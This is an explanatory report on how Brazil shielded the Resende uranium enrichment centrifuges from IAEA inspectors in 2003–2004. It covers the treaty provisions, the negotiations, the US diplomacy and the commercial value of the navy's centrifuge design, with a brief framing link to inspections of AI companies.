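# Brazil's shielding of the Resende centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, and what it suggests about AI inspections

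## What is the Resende plant, and which inspection rules applied to it?

The Resende plant enriches uranium in south-eastern Brazil. The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) runs it to make fuel for the country's nuclear power stations, using centrifuges that the Brazilian navy designed. In 2004, while the plant was still under construction, inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Brazil covered the centrifuges, and its officials said they were protecting Brazilian technology. That November, the two sides agreed on a way to verify the plant without a full view of the centrifuges. Inspectors often need to check things that their owners have good reason to hide from competitors, and companies that develop artificial intelligence have such secrets too.

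### Enrichment and the cascade

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7% is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form (isotope) that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to about 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Inspectors classify uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

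The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment relies on their small difference in weight. In a gas centrifuge, uranium hexafluoride gas enters a tall, thin cylinder that spins in a vacuum at very high speed. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Scoops draw off a richer stream and a poorer one. A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly and handles very little of it, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. Centrifuges connected in parallel form a stage, which can process more gas than one machine. Each stage sends its richer stream up to the next stage and its poorer stream back down. Enriched product leaves at the top, and the depleted remainder, called tails, leaves at the bottom.

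The centrifuge's design doesn't fix the level of enrichment. An operator who wants more than 5% can re-pipe the machines into a longer series of stages, or collect the 5% product and feed it through again. Going from 5% to 90% also takes much less separation than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. The plant must remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 5%, and only about 132 more to reach 90%.

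Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. If *x* is the share of uranium-235, each kilogram of material has a value V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and the work equals the total value of the product and tails minus that of the feed. With tails at 0.3%, making a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units. About 150 of those go into making the 21 kilograms of 5% material needed for it, if the second step, from 5% to 90%, leaves tails at the natural level. Making the reactor fuel therefore takes more than three quarters of the work needed for weapon material. An operator would still have to do the rest without the inspectors noticing, and how much they could notice became the technical question at Resende.

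### From the German nozzle to the navy's centrifuge

Brazil wanted to enrich uranium long before it had a plant. In the 1950s the director of its National Research Council, Álvaro Alberto, went to Germany to buy experimental centrifuges, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*. Squassoni and Fite's 2005 article *Brazil as Litmus Test* says British occupation authorities blocked the delivery, though by some accounts three machines still reached Brazil.

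The big attempt came in 1975, when West Germany agreed to supply two power reactors, with six more planned, and plants for every stage of making and reprocessing fuel. Squassoni and Fite attribute Brazil's hurry to the 1973 oil shocks, rivalry with Argentina and the Nixon administration's announcement that it would soon stop taking new orders for enriched fuel. For enrichment, the Germans offered the Becker jet nozzle, which drives gas round a tight curve so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. The method proved unworkable, and the operators shut down a pilot cascade at Resende before it had enriched any uranium.

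The German equipment was also subject to international safeguards, the accounting, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. Brazil's military rulers disliked these conditions as much as depending on foreign suppliers. In 1979 they set up a secret "parallel programme" to master the fuel cycle without inspections. The air force worked on lasers, and the army worked on a graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium for weapons. The navy wanted a nuclear-powered submarine and chose centrifuges.

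The navy got furthest. According to Morrison, its engineers worked with a research institute in São Paulo to build their first centrifuge in 1981 and had nine by 1984. The government announced the navy's success in September 1987 and opened a pilot plant the next year at Aramar, the navy's site in Iperó. Officials said that Aramar would enrich uranium to no more than 5%, but in 1989 they reportedly announced small amounts enriched to 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. If so, the navy was claiming to have enriched uranium well beyond what a power reactor needs.

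Brazil returned to civilian government in 1985. In 1988 Congress approved a new constitution that limited all nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and President José Sarney arranged for Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, to tour Aramar. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, visited the Cachimbo air force base in northern Brazil and shovelled earth into a shaft that the military had secretly prepared for a nuclear test.

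People still dispute how close Brazil came to building a bomb. Morrison cites one source for the claim that a congressional inquiry found designs for two devices, and describes a general consensus that Brazil could have built a weapon but did not. Sarney said on television in August 2005 that the military had tried to build one and that he had stopped them. José Luiz Santana, a former head of the nuclear energy commission (CNEN), responded that the work had continued until 1990. Both men spoke after the dispute over Resende, but by 2004 the secret programme and the test shaft had been public knowledge for more than a decade. The plant's centrifuges came from the navy's branch of that programme.

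### Two sets of inspectors

Brazil and Argentina dealt with their mutual suspicion by inspecting each other. Nuclear Engineering International's chronology of their accords dates the start of these inspections to a joint declaration at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990. A July 1991 treaty created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. By April 2025 it had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*.

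ABACC is a serious check, since few countries had more reason than Argentina to worry about a Brazilian bomb, but it is not quite the same as a check by outsiders. Squassoni and Fite recall that both countries used to complain of the IAEA's intrusiveness while each hid military work from the other and from the world. ABACC also counts protecting sensitive technological and commercial information among its achievements, according to Peixoto's 2010 presentation on the agency's role, *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*.

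Outside inspectors gained access through the Quadripartite Agreement (INFCIRC/435), which Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed on 13 December 1991 and which took effect on 4 March 1994. Until 1998, Brazil resisted joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. According to Squassoni and Fite, it joined on the understanding that it would not have to accept heavier safeguards and could keep expanding its nuclear industry.

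An exchange of letters, which the IAEA's board approved in September 1999, confirmed that the Quadripartite Agreement also met Brazil's duty under Article III of the NPT, so Brazil did not negotiate a new safeguards agreement for the treaty. The letters appear in the IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* (2000). Brazilian diplomats often point out that their country's nuclear material is "doubly verified", by ABACC and by the IAEA, as in a statement that the United Nations published in 2015.

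### The contract of 2000

In 2000 INB signed a contract with the navy for a commercial-scale enrichment plant at Resende that would use the navy's centrifuges. The plant was to have four modules, the first with four cascades, and reach full capacity by 2015. In 2005 Squassoni and Fite expected it to supply enough LEU each year for one 1,000-megawatt reactor, about half of what Brazil's two working power reactors, Angra-1 and Angra-2, needed.

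INB operates the plant, but the navy designed and installed the centrifuges and kept control of the technology. A military service therefore held the secret technology inside a civilian plant that Brazil had promised to open to inspection. Squassoni and Fite thought the military's central role might itself have raised doubts abroad about Brazil's motives.

### What inspectors may do

Under Article 1 of the Quadripartite Agreement, published in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), the two countries accept safeguards on "all nuclear material in all nuclear activities" in their territories. Article 2 gives the IAEA "the right and the obligation" to see that safeguards apply. The agency's checks must include "independent measurements and observations", so it cannot simply adopt ABACC's findings. Under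 Article 29, the aim is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". For HEU, the IAEA takes a significant quantity to be 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might use.

Brazil's first duty at a new plant is to give the IAEA design information, which Article 40 requires "as early as possible" before any uranium arrives. Under Article 41 this information includes the "general layout of important items of equipment", and under Article 46 the IAEA may send inspectors to verify it. Both sides could argue from the words "general layout". Brazil could point out that pipes and floor plans reveal the layout of a cascade even when panels hide the machines. The IAEA could point out that an inspector who cannot see the machines has to take partly on trust that the declared equipment is behind the panels. None of these articles gives inspectors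 a right to look at a centrifuge or the owner a right to cover one.

Once a plant is running, inspectors have less access than Article 1 might suggest. Article 74 limits routine inspectors to "the strategic points specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", which are detailed annexes that the IAEA, ABACC and the country negotiate under Article 37. Strategic points are the places that together yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. Until the parties have agreed on these points, inspectors may visit any location where the country's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. That rule is of little use at a plant that has not yet received any uranium, where inspectors get access through design verification instead.

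The agreement also limits how much time inspectors can spend at the plant and sets how much notice they must give. For a plant that handles nothing above 5%, Article 81 requires a week's notice of a routine inspection, although Article 82 lets the IAEA make some unannounced. Article 78 caps the yearly inspection effort at 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram", which for enriched uranium means the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant that ships 20 tonnes a year at 4% has 20,000 × 0.04² = 32 effective kilograms in its product, which gives a ceiling of about 113 inspector-days. Above 5%, the notice shortens to 24 hours and the ceiling rises steeply. The lighter rules therefore depend on the plant staying below its declared limit, which is one of the things inspectors check.

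### What owners may protect

The same agreement also protects secrets. Under Article 4, the IAEA must avoid "hampering the economic and technological development" of the two countries and fulfil its obligations "taking into account the requirement for the Agency to preserve technological secrets". Article 5 obliges it to take "every precaution" with confidential information. Under Article 7, it may require "only the minimum amount of information and data" that it needs for its task, and a country may ask it to examine especially sensitive design documents on the spot, without taking copies.

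Article 44, which comes closest to the situation at Resende, allows a "special material balance area" around any process step that involves "technologically, industrially or commercially sensitive information". A material balance area is a zone with its own records of the uranium that enters, leaves and remains. If the parties draw one tightly around a secret process, inspectors measure at its edges and look for material unaccounted for, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts. The article gave Brazil respectable grounds for arguing that inspectors need not see everything. But the definitions in Article 98 require that every transfer into or out of the area can be determined and, when necessary, the stock inside, so declaring a step secret is not enough.

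The phrase "preserve technological secrets" can be read in two ways. It could mean that inspectors may see a secret but must keep it confidential, as under Article 5. It could also mean that the IAEA must arrange its inspections so that it never learns the secret, which is the idea behind the examination of documents on the spot and the special area. Brazil's panels fit only the second reading, because they shielded the centrifuges from the inspectors themselves.

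The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, contains the same pair of duties. Article III.1 requires Brazil to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Article III.3 requires those safeguards to "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties" and to respect Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

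### No rule for a conflict

No article gives either verification or secrecy priority over the other. The wording of Article 4 slightly favours the inspectors, since it treats their obligations as something to fulfil and secrets as something to take into account. Article 7 leans towards secrecy because it calls for the minimum. But that minimum is whatever is "consistent with carrying out its responsibilities", so interpreting Article 7 requires a technical judgement about how much an inspector needs to see. Morrison, who compares Articles 2 and 4, says only that Brazil's right to refuse full access is questionable.

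Article 13 puts military secrecy ahead of inspection. It lets a country withdraw nuclear material from ordinary safeguards to power a submarine, and it provides that the arrangement with the IAEA "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of such activity". Resende was a civilian fuel plant, so it and its centrifuges fell under the ordinary rules, even though the navy had developed the centrifuges with a submarine in mind.

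When parties to the agreement disagree, any of them can ask for consultations under Article 20, and ABACC or either country can take a question to the IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body of member states, under Article 21. Article 22 provides for a binding decision by five arbitrators. These articles don't specify which duty should prevail, but verification does take priority in the extreme case. If the Board finds under Article 15 that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, it can report the country, ultimately to the UN Security Council, and Article 22 excludes that finding from arbitration.

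Short of that extreme, the text leaves the matter to the people who negotiate each plant's Subsidiary Arrangements. The IAEA also could not use the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens inspectors' access, because Brazil had not accepted it. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA therefore had to agree on what inspectors would see at Resende.

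## What happened between Brazil and the inspectors in 2003 and 2004?

Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA began negotiating over Resende well before the press reported a dispute. In 2002 the two agencies set "boundary conditions", the constraints that any inspection plan for the plant would have to meet. In January 2003 the IAEA proposed a safeguards approach (the set of measures agreed for one plant) for the first module, which Brazil was then building. ABACC's staff developed the proposal with the Brazilian nuclear authority, according to ABACC's annual report (ABACC 2003). In April the IAEA asked for new conditions that went beyond the first module.

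### Brazil and ABACC agree first

After April 2003 ABACC and Brazil worked out a plan between themselves, and in September they agreed on an approach for the plant's first two cascades. It relied on perimeter control, in which inspectors watch and measure what crosses the edge of the centrifuge area. They would use cameras, seals and instruments that measure uranium without taking samples. ABACC bought an encrypted camera system for Resende, and the cost of equipping the plant was one reason ABACC's 2004 budget rose by 3.38%, to about $2.7 million.

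ABACC had designed the September agreement to meet its own duties under the 1991 treaty, so the agreement did not bind the IAEA, which has to make its own measurements. ABACC was also not wholly separate from the Brazilian government. Brazil later pointed to ABACC's consent, but Brazilian officials held two of the four seats on ABACC's governing Commission, and Argentine officials held the other two. The Brazilian members were Odair Dias Gonçalves, the president of CNEN, and Antonio Guerreiro, who headed the foreign ministry's department for international organisations. Both men went on to speak for Brazil in the dispute.

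In December 2003 the Commission called in a group of specialists in sensitive plants to check the plan. They met in February 2004 and recommended additional measures, which the Commission approved in April, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004). ABACC then attached the measures to the September document as an annex, which the Brazilian authority accepted.

### The covered centrifuges

IAEA inspectors visited Resende in early 2004, before the plant held any uranium. They found walls around parts of the plant and coverings over equipment, according to Slevin's *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*, the Washington Post story that made the dispute widely known on 4 April. A senior Brazilian diplomat, speaking anonymously, acknowledged to Slevin that inspectors could not see all the equipment and said the coverings were necessary "to protect our technological breakthroughs".

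Accounts differ on when Brazil first refused access, and how often. COHA's *For Nuclear Brazil, It's Good to Have Friends in High Places* dates the refusal to 2003 and attributes it to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*, written in November 2004, dates the start of the dispute to April, when inspectors arrived and Brazil barred them from viewing many of the centrifuge components. *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal and Williams, 12 October 2004) reports that Brazil had repeatedly denied the IAEA full access since eight months earlier, which would be February.

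The best-supported dates for the refusal are February and March 2004. In April, the state news agency Agência Brasil reported that Brazil's science ministry had confirmed visits in both months and had said that the centrifuges were the only part of the site closed to the inspectors. The government had little reason to invent a refusal of its own. The outside world seems to have found out in April, since the Post reported on April 4 that inspectors had encountered the coverings "in recent months". For 2003, ABACC recorded only negotiations over Resende. An annual report might well leave out an awkward visit, but the 2003 date could also come from Brazil's other disagreement with the IAEA that year, over the Additional Protocol.

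Some reports also misstated the extent of the refusal. The Arms Control Association wrote that Brazil had restricted inspectors to the area around the plant and to monitoring uranium as it arrived and left. There was no uranium on site yet, so this seems to describe Brazil's offer for future inspections rather than anything that happened in the spring of 2004.

### Why a technical negotiation became news

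The press had begun to take an interest in December 2003. MercoPress' *Enriched uranium controversy in Brazil* (2003), dated 22 December, claimed that Brazil had not let IAEA inspectors into the country. That was false, since ABACC made five unannounced inspections at the navy's two enrichment units at Aramar that year, and IAEA inspectors took part in all of them. In April 2003 the two agencies had also agreed with Brazil on how to monitor the production of uranium enriched to 19.9% there.

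On 28 December the New York Times reported that Brazil was refusing to sign the Additional Protocol, although Iran and Libya had done so. Three Brazilian ministries issued a joint reply. Massarani wrote for the science news site SciDev.Net that the government denied refusing spot inspections and pointed out that it already accepted surprise visits. It objected to the protocol's reach into university laboratories and other research facilities. From then on, the coverage often confused the question of whether Brazil would accept wider inspection powers across the whole country with the question of what inspectors could see at one plant under their existing powers.

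Events elsewhere made both questions more sensitive. Iran had kept an enrichment programme secret for 18 years, North Korea had expelled inspectors and left the NPT, and investigators were tracing the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had supplied centrifuge technology to other countries. Diplomats told Slevin that the IAEA wanted to learn where Brazil's programme had come from and who had supplied it. Inspectors could not learn this by measuring the uranium entering and leaving the plant, though seeing the machines might have helped.

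In a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on 11 February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that countries without working enrichment plants should not acquire them, and should instead be able to buy reactor fuel at a reasonable price if they accepted rigorous inspections. He also called on all states to sign the Additional Protocol. Brazil had a nearly finished enrichment plant and had not signed the protocol, so its position conflicted with both proposals. Brazil later said it was turning inspectors away from the centrifuges that same month. Brazilian diplomats objected strongly to a closed list of enriching countries. One told Slevin that the plan was "unacceptable to Brazil" because the country was so strictly committed to non-proliferation.

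Remarks by Brazil's leaders added to the suspicion. As a candidate in 2002, Lula had criticised the NPT as unfair, comparing it to a demand that he keep a slingshot while his opponent came at him with a cannon. His first science minister, Roberto Amaral, said in January 2003 that Brazil could not renounce any scientific knowledge, including nuclear fission. The government distanced itself from Amaral, who left office a year later, and Lula said Brazil had no intention of building nuclear weapons. But Henry Hyde, chair of the US House International Relations Committee, had called Lula a "pro-Castro radical" and placed Brazil in a Latin American "axis of evil", according to NotiEn's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004).

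The Post story opened by saying that Brazil had refused to let inspectors examine the facility, and reported only further down that inspectors had been inside and found parts of it covered. Other papers reprinted the story, and Gulf News ran it under the headline "Brazil blocks nuclear inspections". Slevin also quoted American specialists who feared that other governments would cite Brazil's example. James Goodby, a former US nuclear negotiator, argued that Washington had to apply the same rules to friends as to adversaries. Yet none of the officials in the story accused Brazil of building a bomb, and a diplomat in Vienna told Slevin, "It's not Iran, it's just not."

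### Brazil's answer

The foreign ministry replied the next day, 5 April, in an official note that Agência Brasil (2004) published in English. The ministry said that the plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5%, that Brazil had no outstanding problems with the IAEA at its other installations, and that it was setting no conditions that would prevent "effective, reliable safeguards". It wanted procedures at Resende that would let the agencies control the nuclear material effectively and let Brazil protect its technological secrets and commercial interests. It said that both principles came from agreements Brazil had signed.

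Brazil argued that the treaties required it to account for uranium, and that inspectors could check this without seeing the centrifuges, by taking samples around the site and testing the uranium going into the machines and coming out. The anonymous diplomat quoted in the Post went further, calling the IAEA "politically motivated to insist on visual access". The ministry made no such accusation in its note, but it rejected any comparison with countries recently caught in secret nuclear work and reminded the nuclear powers that they had not kept their own promises to disarm.

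The note's first principle mentions only the material. The Quadripartite Agreement also lets the IAEA verify a plant's design. Whether inspectors could do that with the centrifuges hidden was a separate and harder question, which Brazil had not addressed in April and which took up much of the later talks.

The ministry added that ABACC had already accepted the proposed procedures. ABACC's secretariat had agreed to the September approach, but its experts had since asked for additions, which the Commission approved the same month. Brazil was therefore relying on a plan that ABACC was still strengthening.

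ABACC took no public side in the quarrel over visual access, but it had been prepared to inspect the plant from the perimeter, which showed that it did not insist on seeing the centrifuges. In its report on 2004, it described the aim of the later talks in neutral terms, as verifying the design "without visual access to the centrifuges", and thanked CNEN, the navy's technology centre and INB for helping to find a solution.

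### What the IAEA wanted

The IAEA said much less in public. Its officials declined to comment for the Post, and most accounts of its position that spring came from unnamed diplomats in Vienna. They said the agency wanted to be sure that Brazil was not enriching uranium to a worrying level, and that it regarded the talks as deadlocked. By the autumn its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, was saying on the record that inspectors needed visual access to be "absolutely sure" that no nuclear technology could be diverted. The Arms Control Association described this position as consistent with the agency's requirements elsewhere.

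The IAEA also reduced its demands that autumn. On 18 October Gonçalves told reporters in Rio de Janeiro that the agency no longer requested "total and unrestricted access", and a spokesperson in Vienna agreed that inspectors did not need it. When Brazilian officials remarked that the agency had become more flexible, Fleming answered that it would "not compromise on our fundamental technical requirements", which she defined as making sure that nobody diverted nuclear material from the plant. The public statements did not settle the technical question of whether the agency could still make sure of this without total access.

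### Pressure from Washington

The United States kept its public statements mild. Roger Noriega, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, said the matter was best left to the IAEA and that Washington did not want "to make this a bilateral issue". John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, pressed a little harder. The United States was backing a Brazilian diplomat, Sergio Duarte, to chair the 2005 NPT review conference, and Bolton urged Brazil to settle with the IAEA so that the dispute did not "cast a pall" over it. Both remarks appear in the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*, from May 2004.

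A confidential cable that the U.S. Embassy in Brasília (2004) sent on 15 April describes Washington's private approach. John Wolf, the assistant secretary for non-proliferation, held two days of talks in Brasília, starting nine days after the Post story. He told the Brazilians that Resende was for them and the IAEA to resolve, but urged them to speed up their discussions and consider signing the Additional Protocol. He said the United States trusted the IAEA to keep technical secrets and Brazil needed to reach "a similar comfort level". According to the embassy, Washington was not pressuring Brazil but was pressing the IAEA to strengthen safeguards everywhere. The distinction can't have mattered much to Brazil, because stronger safeguards would apply at Resende too.

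Guerreiro, leading the Brazilian side, said he had "complete confidence" that Brazil would reach an agreement with the IAEA. He also argued that it was too early for safeguards because the plant was not yet operating. That was a fair point about routine inspections but a weak one about design verification, which starts before a plant operates. The Brazilians then questioned the Americans closely on how the United States would apply the Additional Protocol at home, particularly its national security exclusion and managed access, which lets inspectors get answers while sensitive items stay covered.

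The embassy concluded that IAEA pressure was working, because the Brazilians had promised on the record to reach an agreement before the plant started up. But the embassy had an interest in seeing the visit as a success, and the promise was a smaller concession than it sounds. Brazil had already accepted ABACC's approach seven months earlier, and its foreign ministry had said publicly on 5 April that it was negotiating with the IAEA, but neither step committed Brazil to uncovering a centrifuge.

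The American ambassador, John Danilovich, was blunter when he met José Dirceu, Lula's chief of staff, on 1 October. He said that nobody suspected Brazil of seeking weapons, but that its reluctance over inspections and the protocol was "extremely awkward" while Washington was trying to mobilise pressure on North Korea and Iran. Dirceu answered that Lula understood this, and that he and Lula were meeting the defence and science ministers every week to find a solution. He thought an agreement with the IAEA was "95 percent there", according to the U.S. Embassy in Brasília's *Ambassador's Call On Presidency Chief of Staff Dirceu, 1 October 2004* (2004).

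Four days later in Brasília, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, showed no such unease in public. He called the dispute a matter between Brazil and the IAEA and said he did not see Brazil's programme as the same type as Iran's or North Korea's. Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, standing beside him, said Brazil had nothing to hide except the technology it wished to protect. According to *Amorim* (Marra, 2004), a state news agency report, the minister also said Brazil would delay signing the Additional Protocol because it did not want to reveal its advances at that moment.

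Wolfsthal and Williams, two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought Powell's stance far too passive. They thought the administration was making an exception to the policy Bush had announced in February, and undercutting the IAEA while it was struggling to get answers from Iran. Their criticism fits the administration's public statements better than its private ones, since Wolf and Danilovich had both pressed Brazil in private. Still, the cables record no threat or penalty, so even if Washington wanted the centrifuges uncovered, it was not willing to penalize Brazil for refusing.

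### From Vienna to the November announcement

One of ABACC's goals for 2004 was to restart negotiations with the IAEA, which suggests that formal talks had lapsed after the two agencies parted ways in 2003. Inspectors still visited in the meantime, and the agencies' staffs met in Rio in March to review topics including safeguards at enrichment plants. But ABACC dates the formal restart to September, when Brazil brought a new proposal to a meeting in Vienna. ABACC had helped prepare part of the proposal, a procedure meant to make the approach workable during unannounced inspections.

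The proposal would give inspectors a partial view. An unnamed Brazilian official said that panels about two metres high surrounded the centrifuges, and that Brazil would lower them slightly so inspectors could see the tubes leading to and from the machines. Eduardo Campos, who had replaced Amaral as science minister, described the proposal as falling between Brazil's earlier offer and full visual inspection. At the IAEA's General Conference late that month, he nonetheless defended every state's right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, shortly after the agency had asked Iran to stop enriching.

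Three IAEA inspectors came to Resende on 19 October. They saw pipes and valves, but panels still hid the rest of the machinery. Diplomats had expected Brazil and the IAEA to sign a written agreement before the visit, but the two sides had not done so. Three days later, *Science* published *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that studies the spread of weapons technology. The article estimated that the plant's first stage could produce enough uranium for five or six warheads a year, assuming a capacity of 20,000 separative work units and roughly 3,500 units per bomb. At the 200,000 units it assumed for 2014, the total rose to between 53 and 63. Both estimates assume that Brazil would use the whole plant for weapons, and the article conceded that there was little evidence of any such plan.

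The Brazilian government announced that it would lodge a diplomatic complaint with the United States. CNEN called the article "provocative, and with obscure purposes behind it", and INB called it speculative. Campos was particularly annoyed by the article's suggestion that Brazil might be hiding the foreign origin of its centrifuges rather than a Brazilian invention.

The negotiators played the matter down. *Brazil and the IAEA*, another cable from the U.S. Embassy in Brasília that autumn, reports what Santiago Mourão, who headed the foreign ministry's division for disarmament and sensitive technologies, told an American diplomat. He said that the October visit had mostly dealt with mundane technical points, and that Brazil already had safeguards arrangements for 35 other facilities. Duarte similarly said in an interview on 4 November that a new plant requires a negotiation about how to inspect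 it. Their account is supported by the fact that ABACC and the IAEA were negotiating over equipment and procedures at several other plants that year. But Lula's chief of staff had described weekly meetings with two ministers, which is unusual for a routine matter.

Inspectors from both agencies returned from 16 to 18 November. They tested and approved a method that used photographs to check the first cascade against its declared design. Brazil could now say that the IAEA had verified the design, and on 24 November Campos announced that the plant had the agency's approval and would start enriching before the end of the year. But only one part of the deal was finished. Fleming said the same day that the IAEA was "still in the process of completing our assessment" of the inspection approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*.

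On 25 November, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told reporters that the two sides had reached "an agreement in principle" that would allow credible inspections while protecting what was commercially sensitive inside the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*. But MercoPress wrote in *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) that the agency had accepted Brazil's restrictions, and NotiEn had already said in October that Brazil appeared to have won the "stare-down". The centrifuges did stay covered, but Brazil had also made concessions since the spring by showing inspectors the pipes and allowing photographs for the design check.

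Negotiations over the details continued into December, when ABACC's secretariat briefed its Commission on their progress. CNEN had not yet issued the plant's security licence, and at the end of the month the Arms Control Association could not establish whether the first cascade was running.

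## What was Brazil protecting, and was its reason credible?

Brazil said that the panels at Resende hid a Brazilian invention that competitors would want to copy. Some critics suspected that they hid a copy of a European machine. The navy might also have kept its centrifuges secret whatever their commercial value. The published evidence gives each explanation some support. Brazil probably did have an unusual bearing, but its officials exaggerated the design's commercial value. The programme had foreign help, but nobody has publicly proved that the Resende machine was a copy. The navy had also been hiding its centrifuges before there was a fuel business to protect.

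### The bearing

The rotor, the spinning part of a centrifuge, turns so fast that whatever holds it in place must cause very little friction. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner working in the Soviet Union after the Second World War, introduced the usual solution, a reliable combination of a pivot and a magnetic bearing. The rotor stands on the pivot like a spinning top, and a magnet steadies the other end without touching it. Zippe later repeated the work in Virginia, and it led to new centrifuges in the United States and in the countries behind Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

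Brazil claimed to have eliminated the pivot. Odair Gonçalves, the president of CNEN, said that magnets levitated the Brazilian rotor at both ends, and that this cut friction and maintenance costs. "We believe we are the only ones who have been able to achieve this," he told Braun for *Brazil's Enrichment To Go On* (2005). The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2006) described the bearings as electromagnetic and "actively controlled", meaning that a control system keeps adjusting the magnets' pull. It said the bearings made the machines more efficient and durable.

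Brazil's best-known figure for the gain was 25%, but accounts differ on what it measured. According to Morrison, the authorities said their machines were 25% more efficient than existing centrifuges, which would have been a real achievement. MercoPress reported instead that they cost 25% less than the enrichment methods of countries such as the United States. That is a much weaker claim, because the United States was then still using gaseous diffusion, which an ordinary centrifuge could beat by 25%. Diffusion is an older process that forces the gas through porous barriers and uses many times more electricity than centrifuges do.

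Brazil never publicly demonstrated either version. In 2005 Squassoni and Fite wrote that secrecy kept outsiders from knowing the plant's actual efficiency, and they guessed that it fell short of American and Urenco centrifuges. "Efficient" is also ambiguous. The amount of separation a centrifuge does depends mainly on the speed and length of its rotor. A better bearing would mostly lower electricity bills and reduce breakdowns, which is roughly what Gonçalves described.

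Specialists also questioned whether the idea was new. Mark Hibbs, who covered the nuclear industry for the newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*, wrote about the bearing in December 2004. Squassoni and Fite cite his article for the critics' view that Urenco had tried the same approach and dropped it because it was inefficient. If so, Brazil was wrong to think the idea unique, and perhaps wrong to think it valuable. But Urenco's experience doesn't prove that Brazil's version was poor. Control electronics had since improved, and Urenco may have had less reason than Brazil to try something else because it already made good pivots.

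### What was the secret worth?

Brazilian officials said the centrifuges had taken twenty years and about a billion dollars to develop. The twenty years are about right, since the navy began work in 1979, but the billion is harder to confirm. Othon Luiz Pinheiro da Silva, the admiral who led the work, gave much lower figures in a 2010 interview published in Patti (2014), *O Programa Nuclear Brasileiro*, a collection of oral histories. He put the centrifuge programme at about $192 million over 15 years, including salaries and other fuel-cycle work, and mentioned a little over $400 million for developing production. Even if those sums don't overlap, they total about $600 million.

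Othon said that the technology that had cost nearly a billion dollars was the German jet nozzle, which never worked. Morrison gives an estimate of $1 billion for the navy's whole submarine programme, and the officials of 2004 may have been quoting a similar figure. Othon had a reason to choose low numbers, because he was proud of having run a cheap programme. His totals also seem to stop around 1994, when he left active service. The billion-dollar figure is therefore possible, but it probably covers much more than the centrifuge.

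Development cost is a poor guide to the secret's commercial value, which depends on the sales Brazil would lose if a rival learned it. Brazil would not have lost domestic sales, because enrichment is a state monopoly there and INB's customers at Angra also belonged to the state. Dalaqua notes the monopoly in a study of the centrifuges' role in the country's nuclear policy. A foreign competitor could hurt Brazil only in export markets, and according to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil reportedly did not plan to export enriched uranium until 2015.

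The plant's finances were also weak. INB reported in 2000 that its profitability depended on foreign sales and on a third reactor, Angra-3, which was unfinished. Morrison compares the plant's $180 million price with savings of $10 to 12 million a year on foreign enrichment. At that rate Brazil would need 15 to 18 years to recover the construction cost, not counting operating costs, and 80 years or more to recover a billion dollars of research spending.

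Gonçalves didn't really defend the plant on those terms. When Pomper and Huntington asked him in September 2005 whether it could be commercially viable without Angra-3, he said that depended on the meaning of "viable", since independence from suppliers "could be very important". He expected Brazil to finish the remaining modules in about seven years if it received the money. Correio da Manhã reporters who toured the site (2026) still described INB's role as supplying the country's own nuclear power stations.

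Othon had doubted early on that the technology itself would find buyers. In the early 1980s, he and José Goldemberg, who represented the São Paulo state government, negotiated over the institute where the navy worked and agreed that Brazil would not sell the technology to certain countries. Othon recalled that the countries it could sell to were not interested because they already had it. His remark doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since selling fuel is a different business from selling centrifuges, but it makes it hard to believe that rival companies were eager to get the design.

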